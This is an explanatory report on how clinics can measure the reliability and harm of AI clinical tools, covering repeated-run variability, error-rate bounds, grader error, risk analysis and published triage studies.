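Missing orders were easy to overlook. In the 26 Llama tasks where only some runs sent an order, 72 runs sent none, and 61 of those ended normally, with the agent signaling that it had finished. Not all of these runs were wrong, because in three of the five task types the correct action is sometimes to order nothing. In those task types, the runs that sent an order may have been the wrong ones.

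The pass or fail result hid much of this variation. In 22 of the 43 Llama tasks at 0.7, the orders differed but all five runs failed. A missing order, a misdirected one and a wrong dose can all count as the same failure, but a hospital needs different safeguards against each. A pharmacist may notice a wrong dose, but has nothing to check if the order never arrives. A pass can also hide differences if the benchmark checks only part of the order, such as whether a referral exists but not whether it is routine or urgent.

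Bellibatlu and colleagues found no task that an agent passed every time while the clinical content of its order changed. In the two tasks where an agent passed all five runs with differing orders, only the descriptive label varied. Average pass rates were only 18% to 31%, so the study shows that weak agents fail inconsistently, not that successful agents act inconsistently.

The researchers say their rates don't generalize. Both models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the researchers ran them in a compressed form that stores each number in four bits. When they reran Qwen at 0.7 with eight bits, the same ten tasks varied, but the orders no longer went to different addresses, and all ten tasks now had runs with no order. They used the first ten tasks of each type instead of a random sample, and tasks of the same type tended to behave alike. Many of the failures occurred because agents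 had to write the technical requests by hand, which a newer version of the benchmark doesn't require. The strongest current models might show none of this variation, but hospitals that can't send records to an outside supplier may have to use small models like these.

### Changed wording and changed actions

Similar wording is a poor guide to whether the clinical advice stayed the same. Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, asked three hosted models for exercise plans in six clinical scenarios, 20 times each, at a temperature of zero. GPT-4.1 gave 120 different texts in 120 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 33. Some of this variation may come from the method, because Lee used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to extract the plan from every output before comparing them. GPT-4.1 reworded its plans while Gemini often repeated them, yet their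 average cosine similarities were almost the same, at 0.955 (the highest of the three) and 0.950.

High similarity can also hide missing details. In one scenario, Gemini's outputs had an average similarity of 0.946, but in 17 of the 20 runs the model Lee used as an evaluator could not determine how hard the patient's resistance exercises should be. A patient following one of those 17 plans might lift too much.

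Variation matters to a clinic when it changes what happens to the patient. For the message tool, testers should compare the label, which determines how soon a nurse opens the message. For a tool that drafts prescriptions, they should compare the drug, dose, route and timing. They can ignore differences in phrasing unless those would change what a reader does.

Testers need to make these choices before they start, because the choices can greatly change the result. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that two runs could give a procedure the same code but call it "Orthopaedic surgical referral" in one and "Orthopedic surgery referral" in the other. They didn't count this as a change in clinical content, since the patient would get the same referral. If they had, 10 of the 21 Llama tasks would have had changed content at the lower temperature, instead of none.

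### Two tools that each catch 90%

Pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed. Bellibatlu and colleagues trace the measure to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues. If one run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, all *k* succeed with probability *p<sup>k</sup>*. For a set of tasks, testers calculate pass^*k* for each task and average the results. Developers often report pass@*k* instead, which is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can try several answers and keep one that works, but a patient's message normally gets only one run.

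Suppose the clinic is choosing between two tools that each mark 90% of urgent messages. Tool A has a 90% chance of marking any urgent message, independently on each run. Tool B marks the same 90% of messages on every run and always misses the other 10%, perhaps because it doesn't recognise "heaviness" as a description of chest pain. With 200 urgent messages a month, each tool misses 20 on average.

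| Illustrative result for urgent messages | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Marked in all five runs (pass^5) | 59% | 90% |
| Marked in at least two of three runs | 97% | 90% |
| Five runs disagree | 41% | 0% |

Tool B scores much better on pass^5, but Tool A is easier to improve. The clinic can run Tool A three times on each message and take the majority label. The chance that all three runs mark an urgent message is 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 72.9%, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.1, or 24.3%. The majority label would therefore be correct for 97.2% of urgent messages, and the tool would miss about six a month instead of 20. Repeated runs would not help Tool B, which would make the same 20 mistakes each time. If patients sent their urgent messages again in the same words, Tool A would miss both messages from only 1% of them,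 while Tool B would miss both from 10%.

Tool B's errors are also harder to find. Testers who rerun Tool A five times will get differing labels for about four urgent messages in ten, and the clinic can have a person check those messages. Tool B gives a message the same label every time, so testers can find its errors only by comparing its labels with the correct ones. They need enough cases of the kind it misses to estimate the error rate with any confidence.

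Real tools can combine both kinds of error. Ma and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 to read the records of patients about to have a knee replaced and list the cost-related issues their clinicians should discuss with them. They reran 24 cases, for which experts had listed 180 necessary items. The three runs covered 83%, 84% and 83% of the items, but only 126 items (70%) appeared in all three. That share would have been about 58% if every item had an independent 83% chance of appearing in each run, like the messages in Tool A, and 83% if the model had always covered the same items, like Tool B.

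Nine items were missing from all three runs. If errors at that rate had been independent, only about one item would have been missing from all three. The cases were not a random sample, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Comparing the runs with each other could not have revealed the nine missing items. The researchers found them only because the experts had written their list before the model saw any of the cases.

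## Estimating how often the system is wrong

Testers need cases with known correct answers to find out how often a tool is wrong. For the message tool, nurses could read a batch of past messages, decide which ones needed same-day care, and count how many of those the tool failed to mark. The result is an estimate, because the batch is a sample of the messages the clinic will receive.

### What a test with no misses can show

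Suppose the tool marks all 300 urgent messages in a test. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a tool that rarely misses can get through 300 messages by luck. If the miss rate is *p* and misses are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* urgent messages is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers usually look for the miss rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

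Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. If a tool misses none of 300 urgent messages, testers can say with 95% confidence that its miss rate is no higher than 1%. Here, 95% confidence means that a tool with a miss rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 300 urgent messages without a miss.

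Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 urgent messages without a miss. Only 2% of the clinic's messages are urgent, so nurses would have to read about 15,000 messages to find 300 urgent ones, and about 150,000 to find 3,000. At a minute each, reading 15,000 messages would take 250 hours. Testers could save time by collecting only the messages that staff treated as urgent when they arrived, but that would leave out urgent messages nobody recognised, which the tool may also be more likely to miss.

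A test that allows no misses also rejects many good tools. A tool with a true miss rate of 0.5% would pass the 300-message test only 22% of the time, and even one with a rate of 0.1% would fail about a quarter of the time. Testers can reject fewer good tools by using a larger test that allows a miss or two. To support the same 1% limit, they need about 475 urgent messages if they allow one miss, or about 630 if they allow two. They have to choose the size in advance, because adding messages until the result looks good makes it easier for a bad tool to pass.

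### Why reruns don't replace new cases

Running each of the 300 messages ten times would produce 3,000 results without any extra reading. But if the tool misses a message once, it will often miss it again, so these results would contain less information than results from 3,000 different messages.

How much less information the results carry depends on the within-case correlation, *r*, which measures how closely the results of two runs on the same message agree. It is 0 if a miss on one run makes a miss on another no more likely, as with Tool A in the earlier comparison, and 1 if the result never changes, as with Tool B. With *m* runs per message, testers divide the number of results by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, to get the equivalent number of independent results. If *r* is 0.5, the design effect for ten runs is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 3,000 results are equivalent to about 545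 independent ones. More runs would barely help, because rerunning the 300 messages can never give the equivalent of more than 300/0.5 = 600 independent results.

A test with no misses can't be used to estimate *r*, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is then to assume *r* is 1 and count the 3,000 results as 300.

Different messages can also be related, for example if one patient sent 20 of them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a report for the AI company Anthropic in which Miller recommends clustered standard errors for this problem. This method calculates the margin of error from groups of related items instead of treating every item as independent.

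### The limit on proving that failures are very rare

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plant software long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy that just met this target would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

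Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The message tool is somewhat similar, since a computer can process a year's messages in days. But Butler and Finelli also pointed out that testers have to check each answer, which can take much longer than running the program. At the clinic, nurses have to read the answers, so the speed of testing depends on how quickly they can do it.

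Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for some period without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running that long again without a failure. By the same reasoning, a tool that has caught 300 urgent messages in a row has about a 50% chance of catching all of the next 300.

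Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less over time, because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, a twelvefold increase in total test time raised the estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. If developers rewrite the message tool's instructions after a miss, the new wording could affect any message, so the earlier clean results are weaker evidence about the revised tool. A clean retest on the same 300 messages is also weak evidence, because the developers have now adjusted the tool to them.

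Most clinical tools don't need aircraft-level reliability. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a moderately dependable surgical robot could still reduce risk, because human surgery is known to go wrong quite often. Demonstrating a 0.1% miss rate for the message tool would take a lot of work, but it is possible. Showing that a chatbot gives a fatal reply in fewer than one conversation in a million would be much harder, because it would take about three million graded conversations with no fatal replies.

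The limit on what testing can prove depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing people can do. Later writers often took the 1993 argument to set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had never proposed one.

### What earlier evidence can add

A Bayesian calculation combines test results with what testers already had reason to believe. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues set out the standard version, in which testers express their earlier evidence as α successes and β failures, using α = β = 1 if they have none. After *C* successes in *N* new cases, the totals become α + *C* and β + *N* − *C*. They define a beta distribution, which gives the probability of every possible success rate.

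The distribution can also be used to calculate the chance that the next *k* cases all succeed. When nobody has seen a failure and β is 1, this chance is (α + *C*)/(α + *C* + *k*). After 300 catches and no earlier evidence, the tool has a 301/501, or 60%, chance of catching all 200 urgent messages next month. If another clinic had already tested the tool on 600 urgent messages without a miss, and those results counted in full, the chance would rise to 901/1,101, or 82%. The upper limit on the miss rate would fall from about 1% to 0.33%.

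Whether to count the other clinic's results in full is a matter of judgement, because its patients may write differently or the supplier may have changed the foundation model since. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues recommend calculating the answer for a range of starting beliefs. Here, a sceptic who ignores the other clinic's results gets 60%, while someone who counts them in full gets 82%.

A supplier's record with other products adds less confidence than people might expect. If all *n* of its previous products met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will too. That is only 86% after five successes, and the formula assumes that the new product is like the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two software products are. They also found that very strong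 claims need very strong starting beliefs. For example, to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure, an observer essentially has to have believed it before the testing began.

These calculations assume that each task starts afresh. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may repeat a mistake it has already made, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues exclude such systems from their method.

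### From repeated prompts to expected failures

Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applied this to four language models, using 90 prompts from a public safety benchmark. The prompts covered 18 risk categories, such as fraud and privacy violations, none of them specifically clinical. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at a temperature of zero, and another language model judged the answers.

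When Broadwater ran each prompt three times, two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B, had nearly equal safety scores of 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. Over 100 runs, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%.

Broadwater concluded that testing with few runs hides large differences between models. More runs find rare failures on particular prompts, but they don't raise the average failure rate, because three runs estimate the same average as 100 runs do, just less precisely. The scoring explains only part of the gap. The benchmark gives half a point to answers that neither refuse clearly nor cause direct harm, and scoring the 100-run answers that way gives about 0.92 and 0.88, so something else probably differed between the two measurements.

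The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as a failure.

| Expected failures per 100,000 requests | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also counting no clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also counting gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

A hospital worried about dangerous advice would use the top row, while one worried about staff wasting time on unusable text would use the bottom row.

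The number of prompts limits the precision of these forecasts. Broadwater's companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports that failures were concentrated in a few prompts. In its three-run test, 82% of model-prompt combinations had no failures, while several prompts failed all three times. This pattern suggests that the within-case correlation, *r*, is high. If *r* were 0.5, the 9,000 answers from each model would be only as informative as about 178 independent answers. The forecasts also assume that future requests will resemble the 90 prompts, but most requests to a clinical tool do not involve fraud or weapons.

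### Matching the test to real use

An operational profile lists the kinds of input a system will receive and how often each will occur. Testers need it because the overall error rate depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the tool misses 0.5% of urgent messages that name a symptom plainly and 5% of those that describe it vaguely. If 20% of the urgent messages in the test are vague, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%. If half of the clinic's urgent messages are vague, the miss rate in use will be 2.75%, almost twice as high.

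If testers know the miss rate for each kind of message, they can estimate the overall miss rate at a different clinic by weighting each rate by how common that kind of message is there. They can't do this for kinds of message that were missing from the test. A random sample of everything that arrived over several months is safer than a set of examples someone chose, because people tend to choose clear ones.

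The Epic sepsis model performed worse in an outside test than its maker had reported. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold they chose, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

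The researchers also measured the probability that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random scores would give 0.50. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. Epic had defined sepsis differently, so the figures are not perfectly comparable. In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

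In a further study of the original model, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) counted only the scores from before clinicians had begun treating the patient for sepsis. On those scores, the model ranked patients no better than chance. Its later scores could draw on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as the tests they had ordered. A test of the message tool could have the same flaw if the stored messages included the staff's replies. A reply that tells the patient to call an ambulance reveals the answer, and the tool won't have that reply when a new message arrives.

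### Estimates for smaller groups

A tool can do well overall and still have a high error rate in a small group. If 30 of the 300 urgent messages in the clinic's test came from patients writing in their second language, and the tool caught all 30, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10% on the miss rate for that group. To lower the limit to 1%, the tool would have to catch all of 300 urgent messages from these patients. Testers would have to read about 150,000 randomly sampled messages to find that many, so looking for them deliberately is much less work. If testers do that, they have to weight each group's results by its real share of messages when they calculate the overall rate.

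Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use partial pooling, in which estimates for small groups also draw on data from related groups. The estimate for a group with 30 cases moves towards the average of the others, while the estimate for a group with 3,000 stays close to that group's own result. This steadies noisy estimates but can mislead if the small group is different. The tool's good record with fluent writers would make it look better with second-language writers, whose phrasing it may not recognise. A clinic with a specific reason to worry about a group should collect more cases from it.

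### Test questions the model has already seen

Public benchmarks are inexpensive and let buyers compare products, but their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Suppose half the questions in a benchmark were in a model's training data, and the model gets all of those right but only 80% of the new ones. It will score 90%, which implies a 10% error rate, when its error rate on new questions is 20%.

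Buyers often can't check what a foundation model was trained on. The clinic can avoid this problem by testing the system on its own messages, provided they have never been public and the supplier hasn't used them for training. The clinic also needs to keep the messages private afterwards, because a supplier that receives them could use them, even by accident, to improve the next version.

Delegates at an MHRA workshop on 20 February 2026 discussed AI that analyses patient samples, such as images of tumour tissue. They proposed that independent organisations maintain representative reference datasets, since people could doubt the objectivity of tests that only the manufacturer controls. They also warned that repeated tests on the same dataset might miss changes in a model that keeps evolving.

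### When the grader is wrong

The grader that decides whether each output is an error may be a clinician or another language model, and both make mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible, which made it more important that testers could trust their method of judging the results.

If testers know how often the grader is wrong, they can correct for it. Suppose a grader marks 3% of a tool's outputs as errors. It catches 90% of real errors (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98% of good outputs (its specificity). If the true error rate is *e*, the share it marks is

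0.03 = 0.90*e* + 0.02(1 − *e*)

Solving this gives *e* = (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. In 1,000 outputs, the grader would mark 30 as errors, but only about ten of those would be real errors. The other 20 would be good outputs that it wrongly marked.

The correction is very sensitive to the grader's specificity. If the specificity were 99% instead of 98%, the estimated error rate would be about 2.2%. If it were 97%, the 3% of outputs that the grader marked could all be false alarms, and the estimate would be zero. Testers therefore need to know the specificity precisely, and 100 good outputs are too few to measure it. If a grader correctly passes 98 of them, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 93% to 99.8%. Measuring it to within about one percentage point takes around 750 good outputs.

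Broadwater manually checked 100 of the model judge's more than 72,000 verdicts and did not claim that the verdicts were equivalent to expert human judgement. If a request had harmful intent, the judge's instructions also required it to count any answer without an explicit refusal as a failure, even if the answer was safe and ethical in its framing. Such answers made up nearly three quarters of Gemma's failures.

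A model grader is often better used to find likely errors than to count them. In the example above, clinicians can review all 30 outputs that it marked, which removes most of the false alarms. They also need to review a random sample of the other 970, which probably include about one real error. A small sample will usually miss that error, so the grader's sensitivity has to be measured in a separate test on outputs with known errors.

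Human graders need checking too. Two nurses may disagree about whether a message needs same-day care, and the clinic's written triage rules won't settle every case. Delegates at the February workshop thought agreement with clinicians was an acceptable benchmark if the manufacturer could justify it, but saw its limits when AI outperforms the people judging it. A tool that spots something the clinician overlooked would then be marked wrong. The delegates suggested using evidence such as survival and follow-up data, though this can take a long time to collect. For the message tool, the clinic could check whether patients with unmarked messages went to hospital within the next few days.

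### Graders that share mistakes

Like a second filter, a second grader helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If both graders miss the same errors because they are hard to detect, they will agree that the outputs containing them are correct.

Software engineers found the same problem when they tried to make systems safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Littlewood and Strigini explained that this can happen even when teams share no methods or ideas, because some inputs are harder than others.

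Language models that grade other models may be even more prone to shared errors, because they may share training data or come from the same supplier. If the message tool doesn't recognise "heaviness" as a description of chest pain, a grader built on the same foundation model may not recognise it either. Neither 1993 paper tested graders, so this is an inference from their findings. Testers can check it by giving two graders the same outputs with known errors and counting the errors both miss. They should include errors that clinicians found in real use, since errors invented for the test may be easier to spot.

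## Judging the harm a wrong output can do

Two tools with the same error rate can injure very different numbers of patients, because one tool's errors may delay repeat prescriptions while the other's leave heart attacks untreated. A clinic therefore has to work out how a wrong output could harm a patient and how likely that harm is. Makers of medical devices usually do this by following ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* lists it among the standards that makers typically follow to comply with British device law.

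### From a wrong output to an injury

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. To estimate risk, a maker traces how the harm could occur. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A sequence of events can lead to a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. Harm is the injury that may follow.

| Step | Message tool (illustrative) |
|---|---|
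| Hazard | A wrong "routine" label on an urgent message |
| Sequence of events | A patient writes that her chest feels heavy, the tool labels the message "routine", and staff leave it in the ordinary queue |
| Hazardous situation | The patient waits at home with an untreated heart attack |
| Harm | Permanent damage to the heart, or death |

Risk analysts often split the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose the message tool misses 1% of the clinic's 200 urgent messages a month, and the delay harms 10% of the patients it misses. The expected number of harmed patients is

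200 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.2 a month

That is an average of one patient every five months, or 2.4 a year. The chance that at least one patient is harmed in a year is about 91%.

P1 equals the tool's miss rate here only because the example assumes that nobody reads a missed message in time. If staff read half of the missed messages in time, P1 would fall to 0.5% and the expected harm to 0.1 patients a month.

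Testing the tool measures its miss rate but not P2, which depends on the illness and the length of the delay. P2 has to come from clinical studies or doctors' judgement. If doctors' estimates of P2 range from 3% to 30%, the expected harm could be from 0.06 to 0.6 patients a month, and measuring the miss rate more precisely would not narrow that tenfold range.

P1 is much harder to estimate for a system with open-ended outputs. The message tool can give only three labels, so its maker can list what might follow from each. A chatbot could give a wrong dose, overlook a drug interaction or dismiss a warning sign, and each of these errors has its own P1, which varies with how the patient phrases the question. A total based on the errors somebody thought of leaves out any others. When a maker can't estimate a probability, ISO 14971 requires the maker to list the possible consequences and evaluate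 the risk from those. For a general medical chatbot, the list would run from mild annoyance to death, so it would be little help in deciding whether to use the chatbot.

### Why an average error rate misleads

The expected harm also depends on which messages the tool misses. Suppose 180 of the 200 urgent messages are about problems such as infected wounds, where a delay harms 5% of patients, and 20 are about chest pain, where it harms 55%. The average is still 10%. If the tool's two misses a month are spread evenly across all 200 messages, the expected harm is 0.2 patients a month, as before. If both are always chest pain messages, the expected harm is 1.1 patients a month, even though the miss rate is still 1%.

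A system with a lower error rate can still do more harm. Suppose the clinic is comparing two products that draft replies to patients. Product X makes 50 errors in 1,000 replies, all of them trivial, such as a wrong form number. Product Y makes only five, but one of these tells a patient on a blood thinner to take ibuprofen, which could cause a fatal bleed. If nobody checks the replies, the clinic should prefer Product X.

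Counting errors by severity avoids this problem. *Large language models for late-life depression* did this for 90 responses from each of three chatbots. ChatGPT recommended less urgent care than was needed (undertriage) in nine responses, and the undertriage was severe in two of them. Doubao did so in 20, and it was severe in seven. Most of the undertriage was not severe, which a single combined rate would not have shown.

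### Five kinds of error

Errors also differ in how a reader could notice them.

| Kind of error | Example | What a reader needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | A note lists a penicillin allergy that nobody mentioned | A memory or recording of the consultation |
| Omission | A summary leaves out the patient's blood thinner | Knowledge of what should be there |
| Wrong quantity | A draft prescription has 50 mg instead of 5 mg | Knowledge of the usual dose |
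| False reassurance | A reply tells a patient with chest tightness to wait until Monday | Knowledge of the warning signs |
| Needless escalation | A reply sends a patient with a mild sore throat to the emergency department | Knowledge that the illness is minor |

Omissions are usually the hardest errors to notice. If the tool fails to suggest a blood test, a doctor can catch this only by working out independently what the answer should have included, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

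Needless escalation also causes harm. If the message tool marked everything as urgent, it would miss nobody, but nurses would have to open each of the month's 10,000 messages within 30 minutes, and the 200 patients who needed same-day care would wait behind patients who didn't. Patients who go to an emergency department unnecessarily may have scans and treatment they don't need, and they lengthen the wait for others.

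### Harmful advice on treatment

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient if a doctor followed it exactly. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Specialists chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, which made 1,100 tasks including the originals.

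Three physicians rated each possible action in a case from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher counted as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counted as an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe. The physicians considered only medical harm to the patient, not cost or crowding. In the paper's simplified example of an uncomplicated urinary infection, sending the patient to the emergency department still counts as harmful.

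The study's current version includes tests from May and June 2026. The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of these errors were omissions.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that recommending nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system did better than no advice. This comparison is useful where patients wait months for a specialist. Elsewhere, the alternative to the system's advice is usually the doctor's own plan.

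The rates don't measure how many patients would be harmed, because nobody received the advice and the researchers did not estimate P2. The automated grader also often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. Results within a case had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85, so by the design-effect formula the 1,100 tasks provide only about as much information as 115 to 185 independent ones.

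To rank the systems, Wu and colleagues gave mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because the ranking stayed stable under them, not because anyone had judged a severe injury to be 24 times as bad as a mild one. On this scale, Product X's 50 trivial errors would count as 50 and Product Y's five errors as 28, so Product Y would look safer. Product X would look safer only if the possible fatal bleed counted for more than 46 trivial errors. A clinic that uses a weighted score should therefore check whether it agrees with the weights.

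*IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omissions and harm from bad advice separately and found that omissions were the larger problem. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 0.09 for harmful advice and 1.13 for harmful omissions. In the preregistered analysis, five of the six models met the criterion for systematic omission harm, and GPT-5.2 narrowly missed it (p = 0.08). Opus had the lowest omission score but also did the scoring, so its lead is weak evidence that it causes less omission harm than the other models.

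Harmful advice can also come from the clinician. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether 21 models repeated harmful next steps that a clinician had suggested, and graded the steps by severity. Keeping only the steps that appeared in most of a model's repeated runs would remove every potentially fatal step for ten of the models, but would leave some for the other 11.

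### Errors in clinical notes

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted errors in notes that GPT-4, now an old model, wrote from consultation transcripts. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, producing 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A hallucination was anything in the note that the transcript didn't support. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

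| Result | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues concluded that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to lead to harm, because a larger share of them were major. That is true when comparing one error with another, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A doctor who checks only whether each sentence in a note is true would find none of the omissions.

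Changing the model's instructions greatly affected how many major errors it made. One revision reduced major hallucinations across 25 notes from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. Another change, having the model list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, raised major hallucinations from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, although it had seemed likely to help.

The final version of one set of instructions produced no major omissions in 25 notes. With so few notes, the true rate could still be as high as 11%, and the researchers had been revising their instructions on the same kind of material. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes note-drafting software. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists published hallucination rates from 1.47%, the rate in this study, to 61.6%. The checklist also cites a review in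 which only one of 30 studies had analysed the risks to patients.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance directly to the public, on 7 January 2026. Between 9 and 11 January, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written patient descriptions (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They ran each description in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. In each of the 960 responses, the tool had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department immediately.

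The tool recommended waiting for an appointment within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%). It recommended more care than needed in 83 of 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home, though it never sent them to the emergency department.

The 52% error rate covers only two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. All 64 responses were to four descriptions, two of each condition, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues tested strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, the tool recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. They suggest that it recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how the illness may progress.

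Another failure, which could be just as serious, involved a description of a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the description covered only his symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal test results, which did nothing to reduce his risk of suicide.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 descriptions to six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, the models undertriaged the patient in 17% of their responses to the four emergency descriptions. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions in a patient's style and let the models answer freely, undertriage rose to 50%. When they kept that wording but made the models choose one of the four options,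 it was 21%.

The fall from 52% to 17% does not reliably measure progress. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran only one of the 16 versions of each description, and on those same versions ChatGPT Health had made one error in four responses.

The 50% is also hard to interpret. In every free-text answer counted as undertriage, the model had recommended same-day care, but the scale has no same-day option, so the graders put these answers in the 24-to-48-hour category. For a patient with worsening asthma, P2 is lower if they see a doctor that afternoon than if they wait two days, but higher than if they leave for hospital immediately. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care was also conditional on something the patient had to check or report, and how much that protects a patient depends on whether they can check it correctly.

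Evidence from patients is less alarming but limited. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found undertriage rates of 2% to 17.2%, and none of the included studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI triage. The study with the 2% rate may have counted only undertriage that could cause harm. In another study, 14 of 126 assessments were undertriaged, but none of these involved life-threatening symptoms. The studies were too small to rule out rare deaths. Even if one study followed up 877 patients and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, by the rule of three.

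### When accuracy and safety diverge

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate systems are also safer, as developers often assume. They gave 34 models 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had identified which wrong answers could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement if someone acted on them, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error.

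The researchers also asked each question repeatedly to measure how consistent a model's answers were. They counted an answer as dangerously overconfident when the model chose a risky wrong option and its consistency was at least 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth column below is calculated from their averages.

| What the models received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers | Dangerous overconfidence |
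|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% | 8.0% |
| Explanation by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% | 1.6% |
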